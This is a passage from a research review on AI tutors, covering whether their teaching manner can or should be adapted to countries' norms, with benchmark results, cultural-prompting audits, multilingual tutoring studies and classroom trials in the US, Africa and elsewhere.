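| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 0.93 | 0.41 | 2.15 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 0.87 | 0.43 | 2.25 |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 0.81 | 0.60 | 2.23 |
| Spark X1 (iFlytek) | 0.74 | 0.49 | 2.22 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 (ByteDance) | 0.59 | 0.55 | 2.07 |

The models were much better at telling students they were right than at telling them they were wrong. The exception in this table is Doubao, the model behind one of China's most popular chatbots, which was almost equally reserved about both. The Chinese and American models asked questions of about the same depth. All the models are from 2025 and now have successors, but the results give little support to the idea that a tutor's manner with students depends on the country where it was built.

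SocraticLM, a model trained for Socratic teaching, did worst at judging wrong answers, with a score of 0.14. The general model it came from scored 0.41. This is only one model, but the result suggests that training a tutor to guide students can also teach it to avoid telling them they have made a mistake.

Zhang and colleagues designed a test, TutorMoments, to assess whether help suits the moment. They used their professional networks to recruit 27 teachers in the United States, all with more than three years' experience teaching math. The teachers read transcripts of online tutoring for American children in grades 2 to 7 and marked where the tutor should have offered support and where the tutor should have demanded more, for example by asking a student to justify a correct answer.

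Even these experienced American teachers often disagreed. When several commented on the same moment, they were unanimous 68% of the time on whether it called for support and 63% of the time on whether it called for more challenge. Zhang and colleagues settled disagreements by majority vote, so a tutor that follows the minority loses points. Nobody has put the same questions to teachers in Shanghai or Milan, who might answer differently.

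### What models do without a teaching design

TutorMoments also shows how models tutor without being told what good tutoring is. At each of 520 moments, a model took over from the human tutor for three turns while another model played the student. The plain prompt instructed the tutor only to use everything it knew about great tutoring, while the detailed prompt explained when to support a student and when to challenge her. Zhang and colleagues counted how often each tutor avoided over-scaffolding, which means removing more of the thinking from a task than the student needs.

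| Tutor | Avoided over-scaffolding, plain prompt | Avoided over-scaffolding, detailed prompt | Challenged students when appropriate, plain prompt | Challenged students when appropriate, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.8% | 81.7% | 15.8% | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.2% | 89.6% | 20.8% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.9% | 62.3% | 8.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.3% | 66.5% | 4.6% | 53.1% |
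| Human tutors | 49.6% | – | 18.2% | – |

With the plain prompt, GPT-5.5 helped too much in more than 80% of moments. The human tutors were no better than the middle of the range. That comparison is unfair to them, because the teachers had been told to look for moments when the tutoring went wrong.

Claude Opus 4.8 produced the scores, and in a separate check it found only about 55% of the challenges that teachers had noticed, so the true rates of challenge are probably higher. It also graded its own tutoring, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that models may favor their own output. Neither problem is likely to explain improvements this large in every model. But the detailed prompt described what the test measured, so the gains show that the models can follow a teaching philosophy when it is stated, not that they would adopt it on their own.

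The chatbot in Lee and colleagues' course had no teaching instructions and nearly always gave explanations or solutions. Requests for code do not fully explain this. On a scale of help where 4 is a complete solution, its replies averaged 3.38 for conceptual questions and 3.34 when students wanted something checked. The share of complete solutions was probably higher than the reported 55.2%, because in a hand-checked sample of 300 replies, the automatic classifier labeled 57 solutions as explanations and only nine explanations as solutions.

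A single instruction can stop a tutor from giving answers, but it can also go too far. In *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) tested differently instructed AI tutors on 150 moments when American chemistry students were stuck. The basic tutor gave the answer in 50.7% of its replies. A tutor with a rule against giving answers asked another question every time. A third, with detailed guidance about problem-solving, varied its response.

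Questions can become less useful when a student stays stuck. In 1,260 real sessions with the third tutor, students who failed a scripted question gave a fully correct reply on the next turn 28.1% of the time when the tutor repeated the question and 39.8% of the time when it addressed their error instead. The tutor may have chosen its response partly based on how lost the student was, and a correct reply doesn't necessarily mean lasting learning. Still, a company that bans direct answers has yet to decide what its tutor should do next.

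### Are these defaults culturally narrow?

Critics argue that educational AI carries the values of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. In *Toward Inclusive Educational AI*, Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues (2025) asked language models questions on eight kinds of educational topic and measured how evenly the answers drew on different cultures' perspectives. Without special instructions, the models scored 3.25%, where an even spread would be close to 100%. This is much stronger evidence about what models teach than about how they treat a student who is wrong.

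This concern predates chatbots. In 2012 Emmanuel Blanchard examined a decade of research on computer tutors and found that its samples came mostly from WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) societies. Some current work has the same weakness. TutorMoments, for example, used a panel of American teachers.

Defenders of the current designs reply that the principles describe human memory and attention, which work much the same way everywhere. Students in Lagos and Lyon can both hold only a few new ideas in mind at once, and both remember better what they have worked to recall. *The Effortless Trap* (2026) argues that learning happens only when the student does the effortful part herself. It cites an experiment in which students in active classes learned more than others but believed they had learned less. If students misjudge their learning this way, the popularity of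 direct explanation in a country does not show that it works better there.

This reply is persuasive about effort, and it fits both the ideals that teachers in many countries reported to the OECD and the work in Shanghai and Beijing. But the Chinese researchers drew on Bloom's taxonomy and on theories of scaffolding that are standard in Western education departments, so their agreement is not fully independent.

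The reply is a much weaker defense of the particular manner companies have chosen. A strict teacher who lectures for half an hour and then tests the class from memory also makes students work to recall, as did the Russian teachers who questioned one child at length at the blackboard. Limited attention can even be a reason to explain first, because a beginner who must guess at every step has more to keep in mind. Whether students learn more from Socratic guidance is a separate question, and no fact about memory implies that a tutor should act like a "study buddy" and use emoji.

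Research on memory also doesn't settle how a tutor should treat a student's human teacher. Study mode's instructions cover details as small as avoiding too many exclamation marks, but they don't mention the teacher who will mark the physics student's test.

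## Can a model be made to teach by local norms?

A company could add a line about that teacher, or about the student's country, to the tutor's instructions. Localization means changing a system's language, content or manner for one country or region, and Estonia has already tried it with an AI tutor. A developer can try to localize a tutor in four main ways: name the country in the prompt, have the tutor write in the local language, give it examples of local teaching, or train the model further on local data. How well these methods work depends on the model's steerability, which is how well instructions or training can move it towards a stated set of norms.

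### What each method can change

Naming the country takes one sentence, such as "You are tutoring a student in Japan." That sentence doesn't include any teaching norms, so the model has to supply them from the text it learned from. Travelers, journalists and business writers may have written more of that text than Japanese teachers did. Naming the country can bring out the model's existing associations with it, but can't correct the wrong ones.

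Writing in the local language is more obviously useful, since many students can't follow a lesson in English. It also forces some choices about manner, such as how polite to make a Japanese verb. But countries that share a language, such as Mexico and Spain, can have different teaching norms, and students in Singapore who study in English would get much the same tutor as students in Ohio.

A developer can put a few sample exchanges into the system instructions, and the model continues in the same style. In one exchange, the tutor could respond to a student who writes 48 + 27 = 65 by asking "How did you get the 6?", as the Chinese teachers in the 2007 video study might have done. The model can copy this without any information about China. But a few examples can't cover every situation, and if none of them shows a student whose teacher has made a mistake, the model will probably return to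 its default behavior. Somebody also has to decide whose lessons count as typical.

Further training uses hundreds or thousands of examples and changes the model itself. It can teach the model a local curriculum, unfamiliar vocabulary and a consistent manner. Wang and colleagues' Socratic tutor for Chinese children suggests that training can change a model's manner more than instructions do. But training also reproduces the faults of the lessons in the data, and it can't teach the model anything that nobody has written down.

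Models follow a norm fairly well when a prompt spells it out, as the detailed prompt in TutorMoments did. That norm came from American teachers, so models may follow less familiar ones less well. A prompt that names only a country adds another difficulty, because the model must first infer the norm.

### Naming the country: an audit of 55 countries

Cultural prompting, which means telling a model to answer as a person from a particular society, looked promising in 2024. Yan Tao, Olga Viberg and two colleagues compared models' answers with surveys of values from 107 countries and territories. By default, the models gave answers typical of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, but cultural prompting brought the newer models' answers closer to local values in many countries.

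*Teachers' Perceived Benefits and Risks of AI Across Fifty-Five Countries* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the technique also works for the views of a profession. The study used the 2024 round of the OECD's TALIS survey, in which 278,383 teachers in 55 countries and territories rated ten statements about AI in education from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). Five statements described benefits, such as help with lesson plans, and five described risks, such as incorrect recommendations. The researchers averaged each set to give every country a benefit score and a risk score.

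The researchers then put the same statements to four models. They ran each model with a high level of reasoning (working through intermediate steps before answering) and with little or none, and they count these as eight models. Each of the eight answered ten times as a teacher from no particular country and ten times as a teacher from each of the 55 countries.

The real teachers in Vietnam, Uzbekistan, Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan saw large benefits and low risks, while those in France and most Nordic countries saw smaller benefits and higher risks. American and Australian teachers rated both fairly high. When the prompt named no country, the models tended to rate the benefits very high and the risks high, a combination not found among any country's teachers.

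Naming a country in the prompt changed little. On benefits, every model except Gemini 3 Flash stayed close to its original score whichever country was named. Gemini's average error fell from 0.56 to 0.50 points with reasoning and from 0.82 to 0.70 without. Claude 4.5 Haiku's error with reasoning rose from 0.33 to 0.38. The table gives the results with the country named. A rank correlation of 1 means the model ranked the countries in the same order as the teachers' answers did, and 0 means the two orders were unrelated.

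| Model | Reasoning | Error on benefits (points) | Rank correlation on benefits | Error on risks (points) | Rank correlation on risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | high | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | none | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.2 | high | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.2 | none | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | high | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
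| Claude 4.5 Haiku | low | 0.38 | −0.13 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Grok 4 Fast | high | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| Grok 4 Fast | none | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.29 |

Gemini ranked the countries most accurately on benefits, yet its scores were the furthest from what teachers said. A model can also rank countries correctly while making them far too similar. If teachers average 2.4 in one country and 3.2 in another, a model that gives 3.1 and 3.2 has the order right but shrinks the difference from 0.8 to 0.1. Tao and colleagues found this compression in most of the models, and a tutor that compressed teaching norms in the same way would treat students nearly the same everywhere.

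Extra reasoning did not reliably help. It brought Gemini closer to the Danish teachers' views on benefits but further from them on risks, and it made Grok worse on both. It made no significant difference to Claude or GPT-5.2. This is unsurprising, because longer reasoning can't give a model information it lacks about what Danish teachers think.

The prompts were all in English, while the teachers had answered in their own languages. Tao and colleagues accept that this may explain some of the compression. All four models now have successors.

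The audit also measures opinions about AI, not tutoring. A model could misjudge how much Swedish teachers like AI and still correct a Swedish student's arithmetic as her teacher would. Teachers' views of AI are recent, so models' training data may include less about them than about classroom customs. But differences between countries in these views were large compared with differences within countries, so a country's name should have been unusually informative. The audit therefore gives good reason not to assume that naming a country will work, but it doesn't show that a tutor would fail to adopt a local way of correcting mistakes.

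### Changing the language

Changing the language may shift a model's values even when no one asks it to. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, gave psychologists' questionnaires to models in Chinese and English. In Chinese, the models' answers put more weight on relationships and less on the independent self, and relied more on context to explain events. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI’s hidden cultural tendencies* (2025) reports that the researchers collected 100 responses per language for each measure, and that both OpenAI's GPT and ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, showed the pattern. Telling a model to play a Chinese person moved its English answers in the same direction.

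If this carried over to teaching, a student in Shanghai who switched to English to practise would also get a tutor with slightly different values. A student in Malaysia who always studied in English would get one whose values came mostly from American text.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, dispute the finding. They tested eight models on 30 to 60 items per experiment, compared with 4 to 12 in the original tasks, and found almost no overall effect of language. GPT's answers changed with the language in two tasks and ERNIE's in one. They also object that a questionnaire about how people see themselves makes little sense for a model that has no self.

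Sun and Wang's test has weaknesses too. Lu and colleagues had not released their items, so Sun and Wang had to write their own. In one experiment, they told the models to answer as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. According to Lu and colleagues, that instruction moves English answers towards Chinese ones, so it could have hidden the difference Sun and Wang were testing for. The journal that published the original paper declined to publish the reply, saying it did not fundamentally challenge the paper's conclusions. The prompt's language probably shifts some models' answers to some questions, but the effect is too unstable for a developer to rely on it to make a tutor follow local teaching norms.

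Language can also change how well a model teaches. In *Are Large Language Models for Education Reliable Across Languages?*, Gupta, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) tested models in English and eight other languages on four tasks: identifying a misconception, choosing feedback, tutoring, and grading translations. Models tended to do worse in languages with less training text, though some did about equally well in all nine languages.

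An earlier version of the study, Gupta, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues' *Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education* (2025), covers six of those languages and gives figures for the tutoring. In up to 200 dialogues per language, a model tutored a weaker model that played a student with a wrong solution. The tutor tried to lead the student to the right answer without revealing it. These are the results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

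| Language | Identified the misconception | Gave away the answer | Simulated student reached the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97.6% | 2.5% | 96.0% |
| Ukrainian | 95.7% | 3.5% | 93.0% |
| Arabic | 95.9% | 5.9% | 94.5% |
| Farsi | 94.8% | 6.5% | 89.0% |
| Hindi | 94.5% | 8.5% | 95.0% |
| Czech | 96.9% | 32.5% | 65.5% |
| Telugu | 95.2% | 40.5% | 77.5% |

GPT-4o was almost as good at identifying misconceptions in Telugu as in English, but it gave away the answer 16 times as often in Telugu. This doesn't show that it was respecting a local preference for direct explanation. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away the answer in only 4% of Telugu dialogues and 2.5% of Czech ones, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 84% of English ones. If the models had learned how Czech teachers behave, they should at least have changed in the same direction when tutoring in Czech.

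A simpler explanation is that the tutoring broke down. The simulated student may have had trouble with hints in Czech or Telugu, and the tutor may then have resorted to telling it the answers. Gupta and colleagues read the Czech dialogues and found that the speakers switched between levels of formality so often that it was distracting. They suspect that Czech classroom language is rare on the internet. A tutor that can't use one form of address consistently is unlikely to follow subtler norms about respect.

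There is still good reason to use the student's language. In another simulation, Tonga, Srivatsa and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating LLM-to-LLM Tutoring for Multilingual Math Feedback*, found that student models gained most from hints in the language of the question. This supports translating the tutor, but it doesn't show that a translated tutor will follow local norms of teaching.

### What 30 teachers could and couldn't fix

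Teachers who use chatbots already do much of the localization themselves. Xiao, Xiao and colleagues' *How K-12 Teachers Adapt Generative AI to Local Classroom Demands* (2025) is based on interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with 30 teachers, ten each in South Africa, Taiwan and the United States. The researchers use "cultural distance" to mean the gap between what a model produces on a plain request and what a particular classroom needs, and they judge it by how hard the teacher has to work to close it. The distance varies by task, so the same teacher can find one task easy to adapt and another hard.

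Where the distance was low, teachers changed a few words or nothing. A special education teacher in Taiwan did not know how to tell a parent that an autistic child would be changing schools. ChatGPT suggested taking the child to play at the new school a few times first. She followed the advice, and the move went smoothly.

When a chatbot's defaults were moderately far from what teachers needed, they got something usable after a lot of work. An American high school teacher found that ChatGPT's test questions required only factual recall, and added "college-level" to his prompts to make them harder. A South African teacher reworked ideas for a Shakespeare lesson around Zulu expectations of marriage because the chatbot's treatment of local culture was vague. Others pasted in passages from their textbooks, or switched to products such as MagicSchool that developers had tuned to school curricula.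 These teachers were improvising what a developer could provide through examples and further training.

When the distance was high, nothing the teachers tried worked. A South African teacher wrote to ChatGPT in Sepedi, one of the country's official languages, and sometimes got answers in Sesotho, a related language. The answers made no sense, and he gave up. In Taiwan, the Chinese chatbot ERNIE Bot declined to answer some of a teacher's questions about Taiwan, and rewording them could not change the company's policy.

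Of the 30 teachers, 20 described getting help with classroom activities easily, and eight described languages or traditions that were missing from the models. Seven of those eight were South African and none was American. The numbers are too small to compare the three places, and Xiao and colleagues did not intend that comparison. They recruited frequent users with an interest in culture, who probably persist longer than most teachers, so the study may understate how often people encounter gaps they can't work around. It also relies on what teachers remembered, and mainly covers preparing lessons rather than how a chatbot treats a student.

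They observe that effort can move a model's answer only within the range its training and rules allow, which still applies to tutors. Outside that range, a model may use a teacher's framing but lack the knowledge to act on it, so its answer sounds local but isn't right.

### A stereotype in place of a norm

When adaptation fails, the tutor typically acts out a stereotype of the country instead of following a norm that people there hold. Suppose a developer tells a tutor to teach as teachers do in China. The model's training data may contain many claims that Chinese people care about face, so the tutor hides the student's mistake behind a compliment. The Chinese teachers in the filmed lessons did nearly the opposite. The adapted tutor is then less like the student's own teacher than the default tutor was, but a developer outside China may think it is authentic.

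A tutor can combine the opposite errors of stereotyping, which exaggerates the differences between countries, and compression, which shrinks them. For example, it might change the names, foods and festivals in its problems without changing how it teaches.

Models seem to make mostly superficial changes when they adapt school materials. Suchdev and Lovato, in *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?*, asked Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to translate 60 math problems into seven languages of India, Pakistan and Italy and adapt them to the local culture. They tracked 66 names, foods, places and similar details. All three models made the same kind of change 62.5% of the time but produced the same result only 33.5% of the time, so a school's choice of model affects which version of the culture its students see. The adapted problems were also less varied than the originals, and some mixed up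 cultures or regions.

Suchdev and Lovato use a scheme from culturally responsive teaching that separates surface culture (food, dress, holidays), shallow culture (courtesy and ways of conversing) and deep culture (values and beliefs, including beliefs about learning). An evaluator could apply this scheme to a tutor by sending it the physics student's message about falling balls many times, changing only the country. If the greeting changes but the tutor's questions and its comments on the teacher's mistake stay the same, the adaptation is only on the surface. If the tutor tells a student from one country to trust the teacher and a student from another to challenge the teacher, the change is deep, and the evaluator has to find out whether it is accurate.

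She needs evidence from the country itself for that. Teachers there could answer the same message without seeing the tutor's reply, and she could compare how often the teachers and the tutor state the error, ask a question or send the student back to the teacher. Asking the model to describe local norms would be a poor substitute, because the model might describe them well but not follow them, or repeat the same stereotype in its description and its tutoring.

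She should also check how much the answers vary. Most of the variation in people's values lies within countries, so realistic Swedish teachers would disagree with each other. In Tao and colleagues' audit, more than half of the combinations of model, reasoning setting and country gave the same answer in all ten runs to at least seven of the ten statements. This consistency makes an average easier to measure, but ten real teachers would be very unlikely to agree so closely. A tutor that treats every student in a country the same way has at best learned the country's average.

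The most direct test is to have the student contradict the label. For example, the evaluator could add a line in which a student in Seoul says she likes to argue and wants blunt corrections. If the tutor keeps hinting and deferring, it is following the stereotype instead of what she asked for.

None of the studies described here has measured how a tutor's questioning, correction or deference changes from country to country. Gupta and colleagues come closest because they studied a real tutoring behavior, giving away answers, but they compared languages rather than countries and used simulated students. A proper comparison would need answers from enough teachers in each country, including those who disagree with their colleagues, and collecting them would take much longer than running the tutor.

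## Do students learn more when a tutor teaches as they expect?

A tutor that accurately copied a country's teachers might still not help students there learn. People who want tutors to copy local teaching usually claim that students prefer familiar teaching or learn more from it. Others reply that one method works best everywhere, whatever students expect. These claims need different evidence. A student can enjoy familiar teaching but learn less from it, and a method can do well in one country either because it is better or because students there expect it.

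The invented test scores below show how the two claims about learning differ.

| Tutor | Student expects | Score if familiar teaching helps | Score if Socratic guidance is best everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct explanation | explanations | 60 | 50 |
| Direct explanation | questions | 50 | 50 |
| Socratic guidance | explanations | 50 | 60 |
| Socratic guidance | questions | 60 | 60 |

If every student in a trial expected questions, students would score 10 points higher with the Socratic tutor in both cases. To tell the cases apart, researchers need to test both tutors with both kinds of student. Most trials of AI tutors, however, have compared one tutor with ordinary lessons or no extra help.

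### Asking or explaining after a mistake

*Turning Errors into Successes* describes a recent experiment that directly compared the two methods with 400 American adults who could not yet write an equation for a fence of fixed length. In one practice problem, a rectangular yard with sides *x* and *y* uses 500 feet of fencing, and one side of length *x* has a 10-foot gate that needs none. The fencing is the perimeter minus the gate, so the answer is 2*x* + 2*y* − 10 = 500.

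After each of three problems, one group saw only the correct equation. A second group also saw a general explanation, and a third got that explanation plus a note on their own mistake. A fourth group discussed the problem with a Socratic tutor, which gave the answer only if students still hadn't found it after six replies.

The Socratic tutor led people to the right equation after 131 of their 206 errors. The group it taught then scored 9 percentage points higher on harder versions of the practice problems than the two groups that read explanations. That is 0.24 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. The advantage did not extend to a problem type they had not practised or to a challenge problem that combined several skills.

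The researchers had predicted that Socratic tutoring would not help, so wishful thinking is an unlikely explanation for the result. But chance alone would produce a difference this large in about 1 in 20 such experiments. The Socratic group spent 13.3 minutes on the session while the others spent about 7, and the explanation groups might have caught up with six more minutes of practice. Everyone took the test immediately, so we don't know which group would have remembered more a month later. Students also received explanations only after making an attempt, whereas ordinary direct explanation comes before one.

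An earlier trial in Turkish high schools is the best-known evidence that a tutor should hold back answers. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of GPT-4 with ordinary study. Nearly 1,000 students took part, according to Knowledge at Wharton, which is published by the business school where some of the researchers work. One group practised math with a plain chatbot, another with a tutor that gave hints and used material from teachers, and a third with only traditional resources such as the textbook.

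| Group | Practice score compared with the textbook group | Exam score without AI compared with the textbook group |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% higher | no significant difference |

PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports these figures, which show how misleading scores can be while students still have help. The hints prevented the plain chatbot's harm but didn't improve students' math more than a textbook did. The two chatbots also differed in more than manner, since only one had the teachers' material.

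An ordinary chatbot can help students learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the others on a test without AI straight afterwards, and 0.21 higher a week later. They mostly used it to explain concepts. The advantage faded for the few who mainly had it write for them, but because students chose how to use it, those few may have differed in other ways.

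The Turkish and American results are consistent if explaining an idea affects learning differently from doing a student's work. Students lose practice when a chatbot solves their practice problems, but they still have to write an essay and pass a test after it explains how gene editing works. The harm in Turkey is therefore weak evidence against direct explanation, and it doesn't justify a tutor that refuses to explain anything.

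### Larger trials with mixed results

A Socratic tutor can also fail because students ignore it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, where students used Khan Academy's exercises with Khanmigo set to coach instead of giving answers. Math scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about as much as with Khan Academy's exercises without AI. The median student messaged Khanmigo in 17% of the exercise sessions in which she made a mistake. Students who expected answers may have found a coach useless, or students may not have wanted to talk to any tutor. Oreopoulos and Low blame low engagement, but the trial didn't include a tutor with a different manner, which might have helped explain why engagement was low.

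The tutor in *Turning Errors into Successes* avoided this problem by starting a conversation after every answer. Some of its success may therefore be due to when it spoke rather than to its questions.

In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates at a large American university. When they compared sections of the same course, they found that access to the tutor lowered grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Students with access also participated much less in the course's online activities, so the tutor may have displaced other ways of studying.

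Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) studied 7,200 students in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*. They invited instructors to design AI tools for their own classes, and randomly chose which classes would get them a term earlier. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 standard deviations when each class counted equally and by 0.32 when each student did. This may be the best evidence for adapting a tutor to its students, since the instructors knew theirs. But they knew them as members of a particular statistics or finance class, which is very different from knowing their nationality. The instructors built 33 types of tool, from Socratic coaches to role-playing exercises, and the trial was too small to show which ones worked. No class got a generic tutor for comparison, so the gain may owe more to the AI or to the instructors' extra effort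 than to tailoring the tools to each class.

Positive results are more common than negative ones in the wider literature. *The education of an AI skeptic* (Deming, 2026) reviewed 75 studies, mostly randomized trials, and counted 49 as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or null and 10 as negative. Deming, who had been pessimistic in January, concluded that AI can be an excellent tutor for students who think for themselves first. The count gives equal weight to a 20-minute experiment and a two-year trial, but attempts to pool the results have had worse problems. *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (Sawchuk, 2026) reports on a review that judged recent favorable meta-analyses, which pool earlier studies, to be fatally flawed. The trials better support a rule that students should attempt a problem before they get help than a rule that the help must be a question.

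### Trials in Nigeria, Ghana and Sierra Leone

Several trials have taken AI tutors to places far from where companies designed them. The table sets three of them beside the Tennessee trial.

| Place and subject | What the AI group did | What the other group did | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, English | Twelve after-school sessions with Microsoft Copilot, guided by teachers | Had no place in the program | 0.23 |
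| Ghana, math | Used a tutor on a phone for an hour a week | Had no access to the tutor | 0.36 |
| Sierra Leone, math | Used Gemini's Guided Learning in half of their lessons | Had standard lessons | 0.26 |
| Tennessee, math | Used Khan Academy with Khanmigo in remedial sessions | Had the usual remedial sessions | 0.06 to 0.08 a year |

The last column can't be used to rank how well tutors suit each culture, because the studies differed in other ways. In Nigeria, the AI group had up to 18 extra hours of English, so some of the gain must come from the added time and the teachers who supervised. Students in Tennessee already had daily remedial math, so the tutor had less to add. The tests also differed, and gains usually look larger on a test that closely follows what the program taught.

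*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports the Nigerian trial, which took place in nine schools in Benin City, and also cites the Ghanaian result. Students worked in pairs, starting from teacher-supplied prompts that told the model to act as a tutor and not simply give answers. The prompts also used names and customs familiar in southern Nigeria. The students also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on their regular end-of-year English exam, which is reassuring because that exam covered much more than the program did. But every student in the program had the same prompts, so we can't tell from this trial whether the local names and customs helped.

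The trial in Sierra Leone is more informative about a tutor's manner. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on 1,763 students in 48 classrooms. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76.4% of its messages and gave a direct solution in only 2.1%. Students' scores rose, though the gain is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49), and teachers reported that students rushed to class for the sessions. The rise in scores suggests that students who are used to teacher-led lessons can learn from a tutor that asks questions.

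But the students' teachers also introduced each lesson, put students in pairs to work with Gemini, led a discussion afterwards and summarized the main points. The students therefore got explanations from their teacher as well as questions from the tutor. The trial didn't test a tutor that explained more, which might have worked better or worse in the same classrooms.

The gain was also larger for students who already knew more, growing by 0.195 for each standard deviation they started above the average. If the benefit for an average student is 0.258, it is about 0.45 for a student one standard deviation above the average and only about 0.06 for one the same distance below. Google suspects that motivation, reading and digital skills hold the weaker students back. These differences between classmates may matter more to a tutor than anything it could infer from their country.

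### What international test scores can't settle

Supporters of direct explanation often cite the OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which tests 15-year-olds. In the 2015 round, students also reported how their science teachers taught. In nearly all countries, students scored higher if their teachers more often explained ideas, demonstrated them and discussed students' questions, which the OECD calls "teacher-directed" instruction. Students who reported more inquiry, such as doing experiments, designing their own and debating investigations, scored lower in 56 countries and economies and higher in none, even after the OECD adjusted for the social and economic background of students and schools.

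If inquiry teaching suited some cultures and not others, we might expect it to be associated with higher scores somewhere. The PISA results are therefore some evidence against the idea that students learn most from whatever their culture favors. But they don't show that inquiry lowers scores, because teachers choose their methods partly to suit their students.

Suppose inquiry raises every student's score by 10 points. In a strong school, students score 520 without it, and 20% of classes use it. In a weak school of the same size, students score 440 without it, and 80% of classes use it, perhaps because teachers hope experiments will revive students' interest.

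- average with inquiry: 0.2 × 530 + 0.8 × 450 = 466
- average without inquiry: 0.8 × 520 + 0.2 × 440 = 504

Inquiry appears to lower scores by 38 points even though it helps everyone. Adjusting for family background would remove part of this error, but PISA tests each student only once, so the OECD can't adjust for how good the student was at science before the teacher chose a method. Students' reports of their lessons are also imprecise, and a score at 15 reflects many years of teaching by people the questions don't cover.

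PISA's categories also fit AI tutors badly. An AI tutor that patiently discusses a student's questions is doing what PISA counts as teacher-directed instruction. A student who chats with a Socratic tutor about photosynthesis isn't designing an experiment, which is one of the activities PISA counts as inquiry-based.

### Does a familiar manner help?

School reform provides the longest record of teaching that didn't fit local expectations. For decades, governments and aid agencies in developing countries have promoted learner-centered teaching, in which students talk, explore and make choices instead of copying from the board. Michele Schweisfurth reviewed 72 articles on these reforms in *Learner-centred education in developing country contexts* (2011) and found that most described failures to put the reforms into practice.

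Local ideas about a teacher's authority were one reason the reforms failed. But teachers also faced huge classes, few materials, too little training and exams that rewarded memorization, and these can make a reform fail even where people like it. An AI tutor would avoid some of these obstacles because it teaches one student at a time, but the student would still face the same exam. The review also covers whether teachers changed how they taught in much more depth than whether students learned more when they did.

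Evidence from tutoring software shows that the link between how students ask for help and how much they learn can differ between countries. Amy Ogan and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding How to Assess Help-Seeking Behavior Across Cultures* (2015), studied students using a tutoring program in Costa Rica, the Philippines and the United States. For each country, they built statistical models of which ways of asking the software for help went with more learning, then tested them on students from the other two. The models carried over to some degree between the United States and the Philippines, but not between those countries and Costa Rica.

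Costa Rican students collaborated more, so they got much of their help from classmates, and the software had no record of it. A tutor that treated their lack of requests as a sign of confidence or shyness would have been wrong. This is a good reason to find out how students use a tutor in each place. It gives less support to using power distance as a guide, because the United States and the Philippines have very different power distance scores (40 and 94), yet models built for one country still partly worked in the other.

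Heejung Kim's *We Talk, Therefore We Think?* (2002) tests the effect of thinking aloud, which is close to what a Socratic tutor asks students to do. Kim, a social psychologist, asked European American and East Asian American students to solve puzzles by completing a pattern of shapes, sometimes in silence and sometimes while saying their thoughts aloud. Talking made the East Asian Americans perform worse but had little effect on the European Americans. In another experiment, students recited the alphabet while they worked, which makes inner speech difficult. This hurt the European Americans' performance more, which suggests that they relied more on words to solve the puzzles.

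A tutor that asks "How did you get the 6?" in the middle of a sum might therefore interfere with some students' thinking more than others'. But typing is slower than speaking, and a student can finish thinking before she starts typing. Kim measured how well people solved puzzles while they talked, and didn't test afterwards what they had learned. Everyone in the experiments was studying in the United States, so a tutor that adapted only to the country students were in would have treated them all alike. A tutor could instead let any student work quietly and ask for her reasoning at the end.

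The most direct test of familiarity is *The Effects of Culturally Congruent Educational Technologies on Student Achievement* (2013), by Samantha Finkelstein and colleagues. Third graders who spoke African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar, did a science task with an on-screen peer that used their dialect throughout, used mainstream American English throughout, or switched between the two. Their science performance was best when the peer used their dialect throughout.

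The study was small and included only children who spoke the dialect. Children who don't speak it might have done worse with the same peer, or just as well. The familiar dialect may also have helped only because it was easier to understand, and that would not be a reason for a tutor to copy the local teacher's authority or way of correcting mistakes.

### What students like and what they learn

Students often can't tell which teaching helps them, so a company can't reliably avoid the question by letting them choose the manner they like best.

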